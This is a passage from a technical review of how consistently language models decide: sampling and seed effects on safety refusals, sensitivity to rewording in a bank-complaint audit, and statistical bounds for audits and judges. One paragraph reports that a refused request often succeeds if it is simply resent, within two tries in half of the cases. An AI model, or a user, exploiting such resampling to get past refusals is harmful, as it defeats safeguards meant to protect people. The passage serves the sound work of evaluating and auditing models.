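| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The average rises from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. More runs per prompt would probably have raised all these figures.

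Greedy decoding doesn't use the seed, so the flips at temperature zero must come from the server's arithmetic or from the judge. The response texts varied much more than the labels did. Llama's five responses at temperature zero were identical for 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5's for only 17.6%.

For each prompt, Larsen also calculates a Safety Stability Index, which is the share of runs that got the most common label. One request for copyrighted content got 11 partial responses, 7 full ones and 2 refusals in 20 runs, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8.

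Instability is concentrated in a few kinds of request. Among the 112 prompts about copyrighted material, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that the models have clear training on self-harm but no clear boundary for copyright. The categories are rough because Larsen assigned them by keyword search. Across all categories, prompts that a model complied with more often tended to be less stable.

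A user can exploit this by resending a refused request. Larsen examined the 454 combinations of prompt and model in which at least one run had complied. In half of them, the expected number of attempts before the model complied was two or fewer.

Many safety tests run each prompt only once. To measure how reliable a single run is, Larsen compared it with the most common label over five runs, using Llama 3.1 8B with a larger Llama model as the judge. The single run matched in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen calls the five-run result the "ground truth", but it is a weak standard, partly because the run being checked is one of the five. If the model were equally likely to refuse or comply, it would have no majority decision, yet one run would still match the majority of its group of five 69% of the time on average.

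These agreement figures measure the same thing as the average Safety Stability Index, which is the chance that a run picked at random from the five has the most common label. With Claude as the judge, the average index for the same model at temperature 1 is 0.926, so switching only the judge changes the result by about two percentage points.

Claude, the judge, also adds some flips because it ran at its default temperature of 1. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses at temperature zero for 154 prompts, and Claude still labeled those responses inconsistently for 9 of the prompts. The flip rate also depends on the number of labels. Over all 20 runs per prompt, it averaged 24.9% with three labels and 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal.

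Larsen's models are small, and larger ones may be more stable. But at temperature zero, Priest's test of a commercial model gives a similar figure for a very different kind of decision. Priest's 2.8% comes from only two runs, and five would have raised it to between about 5% and 7%, depending on whether a few texts or all of them were unstable. Larsen's average of 7.8% is slightly higher, but it includes errors by the judge, whereas Priest's program read the remedy from a fixed field.

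### What a fixed seed changes

A fixed seed may not make a model repeat its answers, because the seed fixes the random numbers but the server's arithmetic can still change the probabilities they are applied to. A fixed seed can work with batch-invariant kernels. SGLang and vLLM both accept a seed with each request, and if the deterministic mode works for the model and hardware in use, the same input and seed give the same answer even at a temperature of 0.7.

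Fixing the seed makes the answer repeatable, but the answer is still the result of a random draw. In the overdraft example, about 255 of every 1,000 seeds lead to a payment and about 445 to no action. If the bank always uses seed 42, the customer gets whatever remedy that seed produces, however often she submits the complaint. Before anyone had tried that seed, her chance of a payment was 25.5%, the same as with a random seed. Two customers who send the same text will now always get the same remedy, instead of only about a third of the time, but that remedy still depends on which seed the bank chose.

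A fixed seed can hide the range of outputs, as greedy decoding does. A bank that wanted to refuse could also try several seeds and keep one that led to no action. With ten seeds, it would find one 99.7% of the time, and an auditor who replayed the decision would get the same output. The bank could rule this out by committing to a seed before it sees the complaint, for instance by calculating it from the case number.

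Seeds are more informative when a tester varies them on purpose. If the server uses batch-invariant kernels, a tester can run a case with seeds 1 to 500 and publish the results, and anyone with the same set-up can repeat each run. Without these kernels, the probabilities may shift with the server's load during the test, so the 500 results would come from a mixture of slightly different distributions.

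A perfect replay requires an exact copy of the input. If a second customer has the same complaint but adds one word, the model computes new probabilities, and she may get a different remedy even if the seed is still 42.

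## Rewording the same case

Adding a word to a complaint gives the model a new input, but to the bank it is usually still the same case. A case is therefore a set of inputs, and someone has to decide which differences between them should not matter. Four changes to the overdraft complaint show how hard that decision can be.

Suppose the bank's prompt includes a few worked examples separated by commas, and an engineer changes the commas to semicolons. The punctuation has nothing to do with the customer's fee, so the change should not affect her remedy. Listing the possible remedies in a different order, with payment first, should not affect it either, unless the bank uses the order to show which remedy to try first.

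The customer could word the same complaint more politely. Priest decided in advance that politeness, grammar and emotional intensity are irrelevant to the remedy. Most people would agree about grammar, but distress can be a sign that a customer is vulnerable, and Priest points out that some regulators expect firms to notice it.

Finally, rewording can weaken a claim, as when "The bank made an error" becomes "I think the bank may have made an error". The events, dates and amounts are the same, but a careful complaints handler might decide the case differently. A language model asked for a more polite version could easily make this change.

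A meaning-preserving variant is a rewording or reformatting that should not change the right decision. Comparing two texts isn't enough to identify one, because someone must also judge what should affect the decision, and researchers draw the line in different places. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) includes rewrites that add unrelated trivia or hedges such as "roughly". *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) replaces medical terms with synonyms, but one example changes "auscultation" (listening to the body's sounds) to "stethoscope". If a model's answer changes after a rewrite like that, the cause may be an error in the rewrite.

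### Large effects from small changes

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) summarises early studies, which mostly measured how rewording changes a model's accuracy on test questions. In tests with FormatSpread, a method that varies only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing, accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that rewording the instructions could change which model performed best.

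In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between the example questions in a prompt. They tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from history to maths. The gap between the best and worst character was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 24 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B, and a Llama model almost nine times larger than the 8B one was no more robust.

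OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 79% when "@" separated the examples in the prompt and 33% when "?" did, a gap of 46 points. Its average over all 30 characters was 69%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance, so the gap mostly reflects the model's poor score with that character. An easy partial remedy is to state in the prompt which character separates the examples, which raised Qwen's score by 14 points.

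Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an explanation for such effects. A model represents a prompt at each of its layers as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. If h₀ and h₁ are the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning, the difference in the log probability of the next token has an approximate limit:

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖gradient at h₀‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

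The gradient measures how much the log probability changes when the hidden state changes slightly. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the two hidden states grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last, so the limit became too loose to guarantee that the probabilities stay close. When Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at one layer, the sensitivity fell, which suggests that the distance is one cause of the sensitivity. But the formula is an approximation for small distances, and they tested only models with up to 4 billion parameters.

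### How much comes from the scoring

Some of the reported sensitivity comes from the way researchers score answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined seven models with 12 prompt templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* and criticised two common scoring methods. One looks for an answer in a rigid format and marks a right answer as wrong if the model phrases it differently. The other picks the answer option to which the model gives the highest probability, regardless of what the model would write.

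Hua and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B on a set of science questions using different prompt templates. When they scored it by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, its score ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when they let the model answer freely and asked another language model whether each answer was correct.

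Sadrieh worries, conversely, that option probabilities can hide sensitivity to wording. The right option may remain the most probable under every wording even if the text the model would write changes. Both objections concern the judge and matter less with a fixed remedy field like Priest's.

Better scoring still leaves some variation. Hua and colleagues also had people check answers to 50 questions from each of six test sets. Only 73% of the questions got answers that were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. For Gemma 2 on the science questions, the figure was 86%, so whether the model was right depended on the template for the other 14%, even though its average accuracy barely changed. These figures don't count changes from one wrong answer to another.

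### What an average over cases hides

Suppose a bank tests two prompt templates on two complaints. With template A, the system gets the first complaint right and the second wrong. With template B, it does the opposite. Average accuracy is 50% with both templates, even though switching templates changes the result for each complaint.

Sadrieh measures this effect with an interaction fraction:

interaction fraction = 1 − (gap between the best and worst template's averages) ÷ (average gap between the best and worst template on each case)

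The fraction is 1 in this example. It would be 0 if the same template were always best and another always worst. Over 11 test sets and four open models with up to 8 billion parameters, it averaged 0.54. Comparing template averages would therefore miss more than half of the per-case gap on average, and a bank could not remove that part by choosing a better template for everyone.

Sadrieh tried to remove it in training instead. Training computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter. When a small Llama model trained on several wordings of the same example, at least two wordings called for opposite adjustments in 57% of its parameters. Averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size. The remedy, Prompt-TIES, has three steps:

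1. Discard the smallest 20% of the entries in each wording's gradient.
2. For each parameter, find the direction with the larger total across wordings.
3. Average only the gradients that agree with that direction.

On the two smallest models, this method and a variant of it roughly halved the variance between wordings of the same question. They lost their advantage on the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. Results under the worst template did not reliably improve either. In one example, the trained model gave the same wrong answer under every template.

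### Whether stronger models are less sensitive

On questions that strong models answer well, rewording now changes average accuracy very little. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. The prompts were a minimal one, one that described an expert and a method, and one that demanded only a letter. In separate experiments, Ku shuffled the answer options and ran each question five times. The table shows five of the models:

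| Model | Accuracy across three prompts | Questions that switched between right and wrong after shuffling | Same answer in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6–98.8% | 0.5% | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.8–98.0% | 1.1% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8–98.6% | 0.7% | 93.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2–93.3% | 6.2% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.6–57.9% | 29.7% | 35.3% |

Even GPT-5 gave different answers to 7% of the questions when the input stayed the same, so some of the answer changes after shuffling are probably due to sampling or the server's arithmetic. GPT-5 got about 28 questions wrong on its first run, and a majority vote over the five runs corrected 18 of them, which contradicts Ku's conclusion that the errors of frontier models are deterministic.

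High accuracy also limits how much sensitivity to wording a test can reveal. If a model is right on 98.8% of questions under each of two wordings, at most 2.4% of the questions can switch between right and wrong. The result is therefore weak evidence of how rewording affects complaints that could reasonably go either way.

The study by Xie and colleagues has a similar limit. They had a language model write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions. A second model answered all 132,000 versions, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores also had more stable scores, which they call a scaling law. But 11 scores that average 98 have less room to vary than 11 that average 60, and a rewrite that damages an instruction both lowers the average and widens the spread. More practically, adding technical terms and explicit directions reduced the standard deviation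 by 41% on coding tasks.

Other recent tests had mixed results. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as open-weight models when the testers changed words or added context. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that use images and text to score behaviour against a written instruction. Larger models tended to be more sensitive to the instruction's wording. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 more robust and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less robust.

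Two papers found little change on average. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no reliable shift in four models over 262 prompts, but it used only paraphrases that two judges had accepted, and it does not extend the result to arbitrary rewording. In *PersistBench* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate in one test went from 36% to 34% after paraphrasing. With 50 samples, that is a drop from 18 failures to 17, but the result could have changed for anywhere from one to 35 of the samples.

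The healthcare evidence is weaker. When Alkaeed changed the sentence structure of medical questions, GPT-3.5's share of valid responses fell from 99% to 94%. The models are old, and the study relies partly on text similarity. Alkaeed acknowledges that this measure can miss a "not" that reverses the clinical meaning.

Stronger models have therefore become more stable on average on questions with clear answers, but there is no good evidence that they have become more stable on borderline cases. In the complaint audit, the newer GPT-5-mini was less stable than GPT-4o-mini, although the two models judged different sets of rewrites.

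### 36 versions of each complaint

Priest's audit is unusual because it measures decisions instead of accuracy and separates rewording from other causes. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to preserve every fact. The styles combine two age groups, three types of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status.

Priest first explored 2,000 complaints, then registered the main hypotheses and tested them once on 1,000 new complaints, which produced 72,000 texts. Each of the two GPT models decided the rewrites it had written, and Jev, the model that returns a probability for each remedy, scored both sets. The prompt for all three systems stated that banks pay in about 3% of cases, so the results might differ under another prompt.

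Differences between groups were small. Styles associated with older, better-educated and wealthier people received slightly more generous remedies. But on the 1,000 new complaints, no gap in the rate of payment exceeded half a percentage point. Individual complaints varied more:

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one of two styles leads to payment and the other does not | 3.8% | 6.3% | 2.6–3.3% |
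| Complaints with both payment and non-payment among the 36 styles | 14.6% | 22.9% | 10.0–12.6% |

Jev has a range because Priest set its payment threshold to match each GPT model's payment rate in turn. The registered hypotheses did not include these measures.

The figures in the first row are low because most complaints got the same payment decision in every style. All of GPT-5-mini's disagreement comes from 22.9% of the complaints, and for those, two styles led to different decisions about 28% of the time (6.3 ÷ 22.9). The group gaps stayed small because changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

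A system that ignored the complaints would also have small gaps between groups, so Priest checked whether the facts in a complaint affected the systems' outputs. A model edited 200 complaints to add a documented bank error with a dollar loss, or to make the problem the customer's own fault. The difference in output between these two versions was 49 to 387 times the largest gap between styles, depending on the system.

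Some rewrites probably changed facts by accident. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 compared each of 40 complaints with all 36 of its rewrites by GPT-4o-mini. Claude flagged a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of rewrites, and GPT-5.2 did so in 11.7%. Both models caught at least 98% of the deliberate edits, but they agreed only slightly more often than chance on the ordinary rewrites.

Priest then excluded every rewrite that either model had flagged or whose dollar amounts did not match the original. For GPT-4o-mini, the chance that two styles led to different payment decisions fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%. Altered facts therefore explain little of GPT-4o-mini's instability, unless both models missed many alterations. Jev's figure fell from 3.3% to 3.0%, but with so few complaints, the true reduction could be much larger.

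### Splitting the variation into components

Priest also tested where the variation came from. Scoring the same texts twice showed how much noise Jev added, and scoring each text with all six orders of the three remedies showed the effect of order. Comparing the two rewriting models' versions of the same style showed the effect of paraphrasing.

Priest measured each effect as the amount of probability that would have to move between remedies to turn one of Jev's answers into the other. The average was 0.021 for the same text scored twice and 0.058 when the remedies were in reverse order. It was 0.091 for two paraphrases in the same style and 0.092 for two in different styles, so changing the style as well as the wording made almost no further difference.

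A variance-component model combines these comparisons. In this invented example, Jev gives four versions of one complaint the following probabilities of payment:

| | Younger style | Older style | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by model A | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Rewritten by model B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The overall average is 0.16. The averages for the two rewriting models lie 0.04 on either side of it, which gives a variance of 0.04², or 0.0016. The averages for the two styles lie 0.01 on either side, which gives 0.0001. Adding these effects predicts 0.11 for the top left cell (0.16 − 0.04 − 0.01), but the actual value is 0.10. Every cell differs from its prediction by 0.01, which adds 0.0001 for the interaction between style and rewriting model. The total variance is 0.0018, of which the rewriting model accounts for 89%.

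The full analysis does the same with 1,000 complaints, 36 styles, two rewriting models and six option orders, or 432,000 scores. It writes each score as an overall average plus an effect for each factor, an effect for each combination of factors, and noise. It then estimates how much variance each effect contributes. The differences between one complaint and another are left out of the total, because different complaints should get different scores. The remaining variation in Jev's probability of payment divides as follows:

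| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Persona effects that appear with both rewriting models | 1.6% |
| Persona effects that depend on the rewriting model or option order | 0.06% |
| Which model rewrote the complaint | 47% |
| The particular combination of complaint, persona and rewriting model | 39% |
| Option order and noise | 12% |

The 1.6% includes both a persona's general effects and its effects on particular complaints, but only those that appear with both rewriting models. The 39% probably comes mostly from the accidental wording of each rewrite, though it could also include persona effects that only one rewriting model produced. The audit cannot separate these two sources because each model wrote only one version per style, so a second version from each model would help.

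Priest added this analysis after seeing the main results, and it covers only Jev. The shares are fractions of the variance in a probability, so persona's 1.6% share does not mean that persona changed 1.6% of decisions.

### Rewriting every complaint in one style

If style causes the group gaps, the bank could rewrite every complaint in the same style before deciding it. Priest tested this by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite all 36 versions of 500 complaints in plain, polite English, with events in chronological order. GPT-4o-mini's gap between education levels shrank by 94% and its gap between levels of socioeconomic status by 87%, while the model remained almost as sensitive to the facts. However, a repeat on 100 complaints was too imprecise to confirm the reduction, and two of Jev's gaps reversed direction.

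Individual decisions did not become reliably more stable. On a scale where 0 means that all 36 versions of a complaint get the same remedy, GPT-4o-mini's average difference between versions fell from 0.147 to 0.138, which could be chance. A likely reason is that the standard version is also a paraphrase, so the 36 versions become 36 slightly different plain texts, and each difference can still change the decision.

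With a majority vote over three standard styles, the probability that two versions led to different payment decisions fell from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini. This difference was again within the range of chance, and the vote required three times as many decisions. The rewriting can also introduce errors. At least one of the two checking models flagged a relevant factual change in 6.5% of the standardised texts.

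### The average wording and the worst one

The bank could report one probability of payment for the overdraft case, averaged over its wordings. If w(x) is the share of customers who would use wording x, the probability of decision d is:

P(d | case) = Σ w(x) × P(d | x), summed over all wordings x

Suppose there are only two wordings, a polite one that leads to payment with probability 0.35 and a blunt one with probability 0.15. The average is 0.31 if 80% of customers use the polite wording and 0.19 if 20% do. The model is the same in both cases, so readers can't interpret the average unless the bank also states the distribution of wordings.

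Priest's averages weight all 36 styles equally, although real customers are not spread evenly across them. Language models wrote all the rewrites, and the large effect of the choice of model suggests that a third model, or real customers, could produce different figures.

The average also combines variation between wordings with the randomness of sampling. For a yes-or-no decision, with p as the probability of payment under one wording:

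total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p across wordings

If half the customers use each wording, the average is 0.25 and the total variance is 0.1875. Sampling contributes 0.1775 and wording only 0.01, or about 5% of the total. Giving every complaint the same wording would barely make this system more consistent, but it would remove all the variation from a system that always paid polite customers and never paid blunt ones.

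The worst wording gives the customer a probability of 0.15, however few people use it. With more than one case, "worst" can mean either the single template that does worst across all cases or the worst template for each case. In the earlier example with two templates and two complaints, the system is right 50% of the time if it uses either template for both complaints, but never right if each complaint gets its worst template.

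Testers can estimate an average from a random sample of wordings, but they may miss the worst one. If 1% of wordings lead to an unusually harsh decision, a random sample of 36 has only a 30% chance of including one. Testers can be sure of finding the worst case only if the set of wordings has a fixed list of members and is small enough to test in full. For example, three remedies can be put in only six orders, and Jev's most probable remedy was the same under all six for 85% of texts.

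The average is enough for a bank that wants to predict how much it will pay out, as long as its customers keep writing the same way. If they start asking chatbots to draft their complaints, the distribution of wordings changes, and the bank has to measure the average again even though its model hasn't changed. A customer who has the chatbot try several versions may also find one that works much better than the average.

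## What repeated sampling can establish about one case

An auditor often can't see the model's token probabilities, but she can send the same complaint many times and count the results. Suppose she keeps the wording and settings fixed, and 25 of 100 runs lead to a payment. The probability that a single run on this input leads to a payment, called the per-case rate, is probably near 25%, but another 100 runs could easily produce 20 payments or 30. The count narrows the plausible values of the rate if every run is an independent draw from the same output distribution.

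### From a count to an interval

If the rate is p, the number of payments X in n runs follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs lead to a payment. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, uses this formula to find the rates that fit the count. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. For 25 payments in 100 runs, the 95% interval has these limits:

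- The lower limit is the rate at which 25 or more payments would have a probability of 2.5%. This is 17%.
- The upper limit is the rate at which 25 or fewer payments would have a probability of 2.5%. This is 35%.

With 250 payments in 1,000 runs, the interval is 22% to 28%, so ten times as many runs make it about three times narrower.

The 95% describes the method, not this particular interval. If the auditor repeated the whole test many times, at least 95% of her intervals would contain the true rate. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves this for a one-sided limit, whatever the number of runs or the true rate. The proportion is usually slightly above 95% because the number of payments must be a whole number.

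### What clean runs prove

For a serious violation, such as a reply that reveals another customer's balance, the auditor mainly wants an upper limit. She can then put the whole 5% risk of error on that side. If the violation has probability p, the chance of n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to the accepted risk of error, α, gives the zero-failure bound:

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

For small rates, this is close to −ln(α)/n. At α = 0.05, it is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three (Painsky, 2022, *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*).

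| Runs without a violation | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Upper limit at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 37% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.46% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.046% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00015% |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 54% more runs, but lowering the limit to a tenth takes ten times as many. Ruling out a rate of one in a million at 95% confidence takes about three million clean runs. At one cent per run, that would cost $30,000 for a single complaint.

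The system must also be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate were one in ten million, three million runs would still have a 26% chance of including a violation. If a violation occurs, the test still establishes a limit, but a higher one. In a table in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* (Pál and Makai, 2002), the limit for 100 runs rises from 3.0% with no violations to 4.7% with one and 6.2% with two.

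Published limits can differ slightly because some researchers keep the two-sided version even when they find no violations. Nazeri and colleagues do this, which gives 3.6% instead of 3.0% for 100 clean runs. In their experiments, each method could generate only 1,000 tokens, which for one prompt was enough for about a dozen answers from Microsoft's Phi-4. None of the answers were harmful, and the upper limit was 26%.

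When sampling finds no violations, the lower limit is zero, so the runs can't show whether the behaviour is possible. Determining that requires a different method, such as computing a bound from the model's probabilities.

### Limits on a sum of money

For a system that returns a number, such as a compensation amount or a risk score, repeated sampling can establish a tolerance interval, a range that contains at least a stated share of the distribution, with a stated confidence. The statistician Samuel Wilks showed in 1941 how to build one from the sampled results alone, whatever the shape of the distribution.

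Suppose the bank's system proposes a payment in dollars, and let Q be the amount that 95% of runs stay below. The auditor doesn't know Q, but she can reason as follows:

1. One run stays below Q with probability 0.95.
2. All N runs stay below Q with probability 0.95ᴺ.
3. Otherwise, at least one run reaches Q, so the highest result is at least Q. At least 95% of the distribution then lies at or below that result.

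The confidence from N runs is therefore 1 − 0.95ᴺ, which is 94.9% for 58 runs and 95.2% for 59. If the highest payment in 59 runs is $60, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs pay $60 or less. To cover 99% of runs with the same confidence, she would need 299 runs. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) also lists this figure.

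A tolerance interval uses the same formula as the zero-failure bound, but the auditor chooses in advance the share of runs it must cover and takes the dollar limit from the results. For the zero-failure bound, she starts with a defined violation, such as a payment above $100, and calculates how common it could be.

A two-sided interval from the lowest to the highest result takes more runs. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) notes that the guarantee depends only on how many results lie within the limits. Leaving out the two ends is therefore equivalent to using the second-highest result as a one-sided limit. That limit is too low if none of the runs, or exactly one, reaches Q, so the confidence is:

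1 − 0.95ᴺ − N × 0.05 × 0.95ᴺ⁻¹

It reaches 95% at 93 runs. The derivation assumes no two results are equal, but ties, such as several payments of exactly $35, can only increase the share covered.

Engineers use these limits to check nuclear safety calculations, but some have criticised them for showing little about extreme results. Pál and Makai simulated 1,000 tests of 58 runs each, drawing from a distribution in which 95% of values were below 27.7. The highest result exceeded 27.7 in 949 tests, as the theory predicts, but it ranged from 22.6 to 132.3 across the tests. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) adds that repeating the test has an even chance of producing a higher maximum.

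Up to 5% of runs could therefore pay more than the auditor's $60, and the interval doesn't show whether they would pay $61 or $60,000. If she sets separate 95% limits for the payment and a risk score, up to 10% of runs could fall outside at least one of them.

### Answers that have not appeared yet

Suppose the bank also asks the model to explain each refusal in its own words, and a judge groups the explanations by the reason they give. Nobody can list the possible reasons beforehand. After 50 runs, the auditor wants to estimate the missing mass, the chance that the next run gives a reason she hasn't seen.

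The usual estimate is the number of answers seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If exactly four reasons appeared once in 50 runs, the estimate is 4/50, or 8%. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025) traces the method to Alan Turing's work on the Enigma code. His colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

One simple argument is to pick any of the 50 runs and check whether the other 49 contain the same reason. For four of the 50, they don't. A run is therefore new compared with 49 others about 8% of the time, and the 51st run should be new about as often. More formally, an answer with probability p appears exactly once in n runs with probability n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all answers and dividing by n gives an identity that also appears in *Forking* (2026):

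expected number of answers seen once ÷ n = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The right side is the expected missing mass after n − 1 runs, because each answer contributes its probability p if all n − 1 runs miss it. The estimate is therefore very slightly too high on average.

But a single estimate can be far off. Chang and colleagues say no exact confidence interval is known. One of their approximate intervals, based on the Poisson distribution, runs from about 2% to 20% in this example. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that holds for any distribution, but with 50 runs and 95% confidence its margin is 74 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to five points would take more than 10,000 runs.

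The auditor can get a better limit by running a second batch. She lists the reasons from the first 50 runs, then does 100 new runs and counts how many give a reason that isn't on the list. Each new run either gives an unlisted reason or doesn't, so the exact binomial limits apply. If none of the new runs gives an unlisted reason, the missing mass of the first batch is at most 3.0% with 95% confidence.

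The estimate also depends on how the judge groups the answers. If the judge counts each wording as a different answer, all 50 explanations may be unique, and the estimate is then 100% even if the model always gives the same reason. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that failing to merge paraphrases inflates the estimate.

*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) points out that missing mass does not distinguish between many extremely rare outcomes and one fairly common one. The unseen 8% could be thousands of unusual reasons or a single reason the model gives once in 12 runs. Painsky's method puts an upper bound on the probability of any single unseen answer. After 100 runs, we can be 95% confident that no unseen answer has a probability above about 5.7%. This bound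 is higher than the 3.0% bound for a violation the auditor defined in advance, because it has to hold for whichever answers happen to be missing.

None of these figures measures how bad the unseen answers are. The 8% might be polite variations on a policy the auditor already knows, or it might include an explanation that a customer's nationality made her complaint less credible. More runs reduce the missing mass, but with diminishing returns. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) shows this and uses missing mass to build prediction sets.

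### Runs that are less informative than they look

An auditor can easily break the assumption of independence. If she fixes the seed on a server with batch-invariant kernels, 100 runs are one draw repeated 100 times, and the correct upper limit is 95%, the same as for a single clean run. At temperature zero without such kernels, 100 runs on a quiet night cover very little of the variation caused by server load. If the load changed once an hour and determined the answer, 100 runs spread over ten hours would count as only ten independent runs, with an upper limit of 26%. She should use a new seed for each run and spread the runs over different times of day.

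The limits also apply only to the input she tested. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) checks intervals separately for a single prompt, a fixed set of 32 prompts and a larger population of prompts, because each has a different rate to estimate. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) draw a new prompt at random for each run and apply the Clopper–Pearson interval to the results. Their limits therefore apply to the average rate over prompts, and some prompts could have a much higher rate.

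The auditor could do the same with a random rewording of the complaint for each run. If she wants a limit that holds for each of 36 wordings, she has to test them all and divide the 5% risk of error among them. Even with 100 clean runs on every wording, or 3,600 in total, the limit for each would still be 6.4%.

The model must also stay the same throughout the test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 commercial language model endpoints with hourly requests for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be more stable. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers declined to share details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly.

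A model's name may not reveal such changes. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes how a provider can change the way it serves a model while keeping the same dated label. If this happens during a test, the test gives a limit on the average rate across two systems, only one of which is still in use.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect model changes using few tokens. The method searches for inputs on which a tiny change to the model greatly alters the outputs, then samples those inputs repeatedly. The auditor could include such inputs in her test and start again if their results shift. If the model changed after the test, her limit would still be valid, but only for a system the bank no longer uses.

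### When the judge makes mistakes

So far, the auditor has known which runs contained a violation. In practice a judge decides this, and its errors matter most when violations are rare. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the effect of such errors, which for violations becomes:

flagged rate = (share of violations caught × true rate) + (share of harmless replies flagged × (1 − true rate))

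Suppose the true violation rate is 0.1% and the judge is wrong 1% of the time on both violations and harmless replies. It then flags 0.99 × 0.1% + 1% × 99.9%, or about 1.1% of runs. In 1,000 runs, the auditor would see about 11 flags, about ten of them false.

If the judge falsely flags 1% of runs, even a perfect system would fail a test for a limit of 0.1%, because the test requires about 3,000 clean runs and the judge would flag about 30 of them. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), the relative error from false flags grows with the false-flag rate divided by the true rate. At the 0.1% limit, that ratio is ten. The inconsistent labels from Larsen's judge suggest that an error rate of 1% is not unusually high.

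If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, she can solve the formula for the true rate. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (flagged rate − share of harmless replies flagged) ÷ (share of violations caught − share of harmless replies flagged)

In the example, this is (1.098% − 1%) ÷ (99% − 1%), which is 0.1% again. But she has to estimate the error rates from replies that people have labelled. If the judge wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 harmless replies, its true false-flag rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, a range much wider than the 0.1% she wants to measure. Estimating the false-flag rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 150,000 labelled replies. It would be easier to have people read all 3,000 test replies, or at least the 30 or so that the judge flags.

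Reading only the flagged replies removes false flags but does not find violations that the judge missed. If the judge catches only half of the violations, a limit of 0.3% on the flagged rate becomes a limit of 0.6% on the true rate. If it catches almost none, runs without flags are almost no evidence that violations are rare.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports such a case from a company whose AI agent takes food and drink orders. An automated check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects. A language model also scored the conversations for quality, and in a later set of 220 it noted a suspected bug in 125. But the automated check did not use those scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule. No correction formula can recover the true defect rate from zero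 flags if the check can't detect the defects.

### Stopping early

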